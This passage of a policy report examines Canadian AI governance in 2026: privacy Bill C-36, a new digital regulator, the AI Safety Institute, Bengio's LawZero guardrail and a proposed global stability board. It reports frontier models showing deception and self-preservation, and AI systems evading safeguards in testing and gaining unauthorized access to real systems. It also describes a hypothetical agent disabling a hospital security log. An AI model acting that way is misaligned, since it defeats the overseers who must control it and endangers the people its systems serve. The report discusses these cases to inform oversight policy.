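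The bill would also restrict surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal data to charge someone more. An online shop might raise the price of a flight for someone who has searched for it five times. Solomon said the government wanted to be "super careful" about this, and The Canadian Press reported in *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules* (2026) that the restrictions would probably not start until 2028 or later. Caution makes some sense, because shops also use personal data to offer loyalty discounts, and a careless rule could ban those too. But as a result, the bill does not yet specify exactly which practices businesses would have to stop.

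The bill contains no successor to AIDA. The law firm WeirFoulds described AI regulation as "effectively unbundled" from privacy. The government kept rules on automated decisions about individuals but left out AIDA's duties to assess risks, reduce bias and report publicly.

### Who would enforce it

Bill C-34 would create the Digital Safety Commission, and Bill C-36 would add privacy to its work and rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. One of its commissioners would take over responsibility for private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of the government and answers to Parliament. According to Gowling WLG, the tribunal that the Trudeau government had planned has been dropped.

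A single body would address Martin-Bariteau's concern about having two regulators for the same problem. If a chatbot collected a child's private information and then gave the child dangerous advice, one commission could investigate both the privacy and safety issues. Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work* reported that some experts praised the plan and others were concerned about it.

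Much of the concern is about independence. David Loukidelis, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia, called the transfer unnecessarily risky on *Episode 275* of Geist's podcast, Law Bytes. OpenMedia's campaign page *Fix Bill C-36* objects that cabinet would appoint the Commission and that the Commission would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment. Critics made a similar objection to AIDA. The Commission would be more independent of the minister than AIDA's official would have been, but less independent than the Privacy Commissioner is now.

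Solomon's answer has been that the regulator will be strong. At ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal, he affirmed that Canada would have a regulator with "teeth", as Nichols (2026) reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*. The Privacy Commissioner cannot fine companies under PIPEDA, so the new body would be a real change. However, Parliament could give the commissioner the same power to fine, so the need for stronger penalties does not explain why enforcement has to move to a new body.

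### A company that screens job applicants

Suppose a bank and a chain of shops in Manitoba buy the same AI system to rank job applicants. The system was trained on past hiring decisions and gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment. As a result, it rejects more women than men.

Under AIDA, with the 2023 amendments, the system would have counted as high-impact because it helps decide who gets a job. The developer and both employers would have had to address the risk of biased output, whether or not anyone complained. It would have made little difference that one employer was a bank and the other a grocer, because AIDA's rules were about the AI system.

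Under present law, applicants' protection depends far more on the employer. PIPEDA covers job applicants' data only at federally regulated businesses, such as banks, airlines and telephone companies. The bank needs an appropriate purpose for using the data and must let applicants see what it holds about them, but PIPEDA gives them no specific right to an explanation of an automated decision. PIPEDA does not apply to hiring at the chain of shops, and Manitoba has no privacy law in force for private employers. Human rights law forbids both employers to discriminate, but a rejected applicant usually has to suspect discrimination and make a complaint before the law is enforced.

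Bill C-36 would help people who apply to the bank. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, section 63 provides for an explanation of automated decisions and for human review. The definition of an automated system includes simple rules and regression analysis, so the bank could not avoid the duty by using a simpler scoring method. *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), by the law firm Hicks Morley, describes the bill's coverage as similar to PIPEDA's, so the chain of shops would probably remain outside the law. The bill would probably apply to a recruitment agency that screens people for other companies, because handling those people's data is its business.

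Some provinces do more. Ontario now requires larger employers to disclose in job advertisements any use of AI to screen applicants, and Quebec's privacy law has its own rules on automated decisions, but neither helps an applicant in Manitoba.

Even at the bank, an explanation may not reveal the problem. The bank could truthfully tell a woman that she scored low because of a three-year gap in her employment. She could not know that the same factor had excluded hundreds of other women, because that pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants' results. AIDA would have required the companies to look for such patterns. Neither PIPEDA nor Bill C-36 appears to contain a similar duty, and the online safety bill covers other kinds of services.

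### How long it might take

MPs began debating Bill C-34 on 21 October 2026 and then sent it to the heritage committee, where Miller and Geist both testified on 1 December. In his opening remarks, which he published in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Geist pressed the committee on the age limit, online hate and the many matters the bill leaves to regulation. By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. Miller said he was open to changes. Because the Liberals have a majority, he will largely decide which amendments pass.

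Solomon's bill started more slowly. MPs had not begun debating it at second reading by late August, according to Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). Even after it passes, companies may have years before they must comply. Geist estimates that the law would take effect around 2030, Parliament Audit reported in *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). In *Years of Uncertainty* (2026), Geist argued that the government's digital bills, from surveillance to privacy and social media, repeatedly leave key decisions to regulations that take years to complete.

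AI for All argues that Canadians are slow to adopt AI because they do not trust it, and that privacy law is part of the remedy. The delay also weakens this argument, because a law that starts in 2030 would have only four years to help meet the 2034 target.

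## AI safety: the Safety Institute, frontier models and the proposed global board

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, can act in ways their developers did not intend, and privacy and online safety law can do little about it. Researchers call the difficulty of preventing such behaviour the alignment problem. Solomon has responded with a research institute, public money for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and, since September 2026, talks about a new international body.

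### An institute that can only ask

The Trudeau government set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024, two months before AIDA lapsed, with $50 million over five years. Its research has two streams (Government of Canada, 2025). In one, scientists propose their own projects through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. In the other, the National Research Council runs government-directed projects. In 2025 the institute also joined counterparts from other countries in testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

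On 30 July 2025 Solomon announced that the institute would give $1 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. That was about 3 per cent of the fund's $29 million. Other backers included Amazon Web Services. The project offers researchers grants of up to $1.8 million, computing power that universities can seldom afford, and venture capital for alignment work with commercial uses. Bengio sits on its advisory board.

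The 2026 strategy added another $50 million for the institute to track emerging risks, do technical research and carry out what the Government of Canada calls "transparent evaluations" of AI models. In November, Solomon said the institute's work also covered model releases and incident reporting.

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, report an incident or delay a release. It depends on developers to cooperate, and the strategy promises only that Canada will "proactively work with" frontier companies. Developers have more reason to refuse or limit access when they have found a serious problem or are rushing to catch up with a rival, which is when an outside test would be most useful. Champagne's amendments to AIDA would have made assessment before release a legal duty.

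### What Solomon said about extreme risk

Solomon said little about catastrophic risk in his first months, apart from complaining in June 2025 about too many "warnings". When he announced the British partnership that July, he called the moment a "hinge" in the story of AI and said he wanted systems that were "not only powerful but also reliable". He did not say whether "reliable" meant, for example, a chatbot that gives correct tax advice or an agent that does not deceive its users.

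Solomon was more specific about research when Ottawa agreed to back LawZero, Bengio's non-profit laboratory. In The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, he said that "safety research cannot be an afterthought" and that it had to develop alongside AI's capabilities.

AI for All mentions that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but it does so in a passage about why so few people and businesses use the technology. The strategy promises protection against cyber and national security threats from advanced AI, but Solomon's foreword does not mention the possibility of people losing control of AI systems.

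By September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, which he said would require companies to coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him.

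At the ALL IN conference in Montreal on 16 September, Solomon was asked directly whether he believed AI posed an existential risk. He didn't dismiss the risk, but he still didn't say whether he believed in it. "We take all the risks seriously," he replied. He said such warnings were not new and that the government had "already taken a lot of action", citing funding for the Safety Institute as an example. He also called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing".

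### The Vancouver answer

At a press conference in Vancouver on 10 November, Jäger (2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*) asked Solomon whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI and whether it had enough safeguards. Solomon first pointed to products that are already regulated. He said a company can't develop an AI medical device "and just release it", because the device still needs approval.

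He then distinguished such products from "what's happening at the frontier", which he called "a real concern". He named the alignment problem, explaining that people expect a system to do one thing "and it goes rogue and does something else". He said there was "a domestic response" and "an international response".

Solomon said his first priority in the domestic response was the safety of Canadians, their children, their privacy and their data. He cited his privacy bill, with its right to have deepfakes deleted and its limits on surveillance pricing, and the new digital regulator. He also mentioned the extra $50 million for the Safety Institute and its work with Britain on alignment. The international response was the Technology Stability Board, which he and Carney had proposed for cooperation on AI safety. He added, "To solve the alignment problem, you've got to build better AI," and pointed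 to Bengio's work. He finished with the government's efforts to protect its own systems from cyberattacks.

Most of the domestic list is unrelated to the problem he had just described. A right to have a deepfake deleted doesn't help if an AI agent breaks into a computer network that its developer told it to leave alone. The Safety Institute's work is relevant, but the institute can only test what companies let it test.

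"Build better AI" is more of an answer, since solving the alignment problem requires technical progress. But Amodei and others wanted to slow down because they feared AI would become dangerous before researchers had made that progress. Solomon's answer doesn't address what Canada should do if better AI arrives too late.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. According to Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the laboratory says it is responding to evidence of deception, self-preservation and misaligned goals in frontier models. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, co-president Sam Ramadori said the safety situation with these models gets worse "the smarter they get".

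LawZero's proposed solution is Scientist AI. Most leading companies are building agents, which take actions to reach a goal. Fortin (2026) explains in *ALL IN 2026* that Scientist AI would analyse information and give answers based on evidence without pursuing goals of its own. Its developers also plan to build it without a memory. When it announced an earlier grant from the Gates Foundation, LawZero (2025) described a system that would try to understand and explain data instead of imitating people.

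LawZero hopes such a system could act as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Suppose an agent that maintains a hospital's computers tries to turn off a security log to finish a job faster. Before the command ran, Scientist AI would estimate how likely it was to cause harm, and other software would block it if the risk was too high. Scientist AI would have no goal that approving or refusing the command could serve. This is why Bengio claims, as Jäger reported, that he can build an AI incapable of "going rogue".

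Scientist AI might not work. Researchers would have to show that it can predict the effects of a very capable agent's actions without developing goals during its own training. People might also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing what it says. Even if it works as a guardrail, it protects people only from agents whose developers install it, and no Canadian law would require OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer to do so.

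Reports differ on how much public money the project will get. Canada and Germany's joint funding is up to $300 million, according to LawZero (2026), so the governments may end up paying less. On 23 September, Solomon said that Canada was investing $150 million, as reported in The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). That would leave up to $150 million for Germany to contribute. Jäger wrote that the two countries together had invested $150 million, but this appears to be Canada's share alone.

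The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure that LawZero will build in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. It is a large increase for a laboratory that reportedly started with US$30 million from donors. Canada's share is three times what the strategy added for the Safety Institute.

Solomon presented the investment partly as industrial policy, saying it would strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity". LawZero has said it is a non-profit to protect its safety work from market and government pressure, but receiving this much government money will make it harder to stay independent of governments.

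### From the G7 to Berlin and Paris

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025, and its AI diplomacy that year was mostly about economic benefits. At the Kananaskis summit in June, the leaders concentrated on getting small businesses and governments to use AI. Around the time of a G7 ministers' meeting in Montreal that December, Canada and Germany agreed on a Digital Alliance that included work on language models and "frontier algorithmic innovation". *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (Government of Canada, 2025) linked this work to productivity and competitiveness.

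Safety was a small part of the next agreement, which Canada and Germany signed in February 2026. The two countries launched their Sovereign Technology Alliance and identified LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The joint funding followed seven months later.

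On 22 September, Carney signed a statement at the United Nations with the leaders or representatives of 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey. They warned that capable AI systems had recently evaded safeguards during testing and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems" (quoted in The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI reached certain levels of capability. Bengio was due to address the Security Council the next day.

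Solomon was cautious about claiming credit, saying Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" for regulation on AI safety. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading, he turned to its domestic legislation, including the proposed rules for chatbots. He did claim a "very leading" role for the investment in Bengio's work.

In early November, Solomon went to Berlin for Germany's Digital Summit, where he spoke about cooperation between "tech middle powers" and met ministers from Germany, France and the Netherlands. He and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, stressed common AI standards and international work on safety, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). They also discussed support for Cohere after its merger with the German company Aleph Alpha.

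On 9 November, Canada, five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a company could sign without committing to delay any particular model.

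### A stability board for AI

Carney proposed a "technology stability board" in an interview with Bloomberg in mid-September. His model is the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set it up in 2009, after the global financial crisis. Its members, which include finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, watch for risks that could spread across borders, agree on standards and review one another's progress in applying them.

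The Financial Stability Board cannot force a country or a bank to do anything. Every year, for example, it publishes a list of banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. National regulators then use the power they already have over those banks to make them hold more capital.

Solomon has described the proposed global board in two ways. On 22 September, after talks with G7 ministers and, a few days earlier, G20 ministers, he said it would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). In Vancouver he described it as a way for countries to cooperate on testing, evaluation, incident reporting and release. Governments can compare test results and warn one another about incidents without any new powers. But to evaluate every frontier model before release, the board would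 need early access, which developers would have to grant voluntarily or governments would have to compel.

The comparison with finance is weakest on enforcement. A central bank or banking regulator can act on a warning about a bank. If the global board concluded that a new model was too dangerous to release, no Canadian authority would have clear power to stop a developer from offering a general-purpose model because it might escape human control. The board would not replace domestic law, and it would probably need laws granting that power in several countries to work as Carney and Solomon hope.

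The board would also need the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. On the day Carney signed the UN statement, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He had also called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. In 2025, Solomon had argued that international constraints on AI did not work, partly because the United States and China did not want them. He has not explained how the board would get around American opposition.

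Europe has been more receptive. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said it wanted to "team up" with Canada, Britain and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Her offer covers much of the same work as Carney's proposed board but does not endorse the board itself. Without US participation, European and Canadian experts could still test models once they are publicly available and share their findings, even if they could not delay a release in the United States.

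Solomon said at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa on 3 December that something had to be set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Global News ran its report, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, beside a video in which Carney confirmed that a cyberattack on a government website had compromised some data. Cybersecurity may be the easiest place for the board to start. If one country discovers that an AI agent has found a way into a common type of server, others can use the warning immediately, even if they disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity.

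### Binding rules and the medical device

Bengio wanted more than research and voluntary tests. In February 2024 he told the Commons industry committee that Canada should pass AIDA quickly, even if it was imperfect. He also wanted developers of sufficiently capable systems to register with the government right away, so that companies, rather than taxpayers, would have to pay to show that their systems were safe. Under the present policy, by contrast, taxpayers fund both the Safety Institute and Bengio's guardrail. Taylor Owen's proposed duties for AI providers would also put more of the burden on companies.

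Others think the danger is exaggerated or that the loudest warnings serve the companies making them. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, was on the Montreal panel with Solomon. He objected to Amodei's request to loosen American competition rules so that companies could work together on safety. He said a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the bar and "pull up the ladder behind them". The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, similarly argued that a slowdown would benefit American AI companies.

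Gomez also said that the estimate of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction was "not a mathematical result" but a "gut vibe check". He is right that nobody can measure such a probability the way an insurer measures the risk of a house fire. But this uncertainty does not show that the risk is small, and the case for testing models does not depend on the figure. The countries that signed the UN statement based their warning partly on what AI systems had already done. Gomez's worry about regulatory capture is a better argument for having an independent public body set the tests than for having no mandatory tests.

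Solomon's point about medical devices counters the claim that Canada has no AI regulation. AI for All describes an application that Robert Chen, a Halifax heart specialist, built to diagnose heart murmurs in newborns. A regulator can ask what such a product is for, which patients it will be used on and how often it is wrong. If it misses too many murmurs, the regulator can refuse approval.

A general-purpose model has no single use to test in this way. The same model might explain a heart murmur to a parent, write software for a bank and run commands on a company's servers. Approval of a medical product built on the model would show that the product was acceptable for its medical purpose, but would provide very little evidence about whether the model might deceive its users or break into other computers when given a different job.

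Product approval also comes too late for some of these risks. A developer may run a model internally for months before selling it, and the UN statement that Carney signed described AI systems getting around safeguards during testing. A regulator that first sees a model when it becomes part of a medical device can't prevent an accident in the developer's laboratory. To do that, Canada would need a law covering developers during training and testing. For foreign developers, it would also need the cooperation of the countries where they work.
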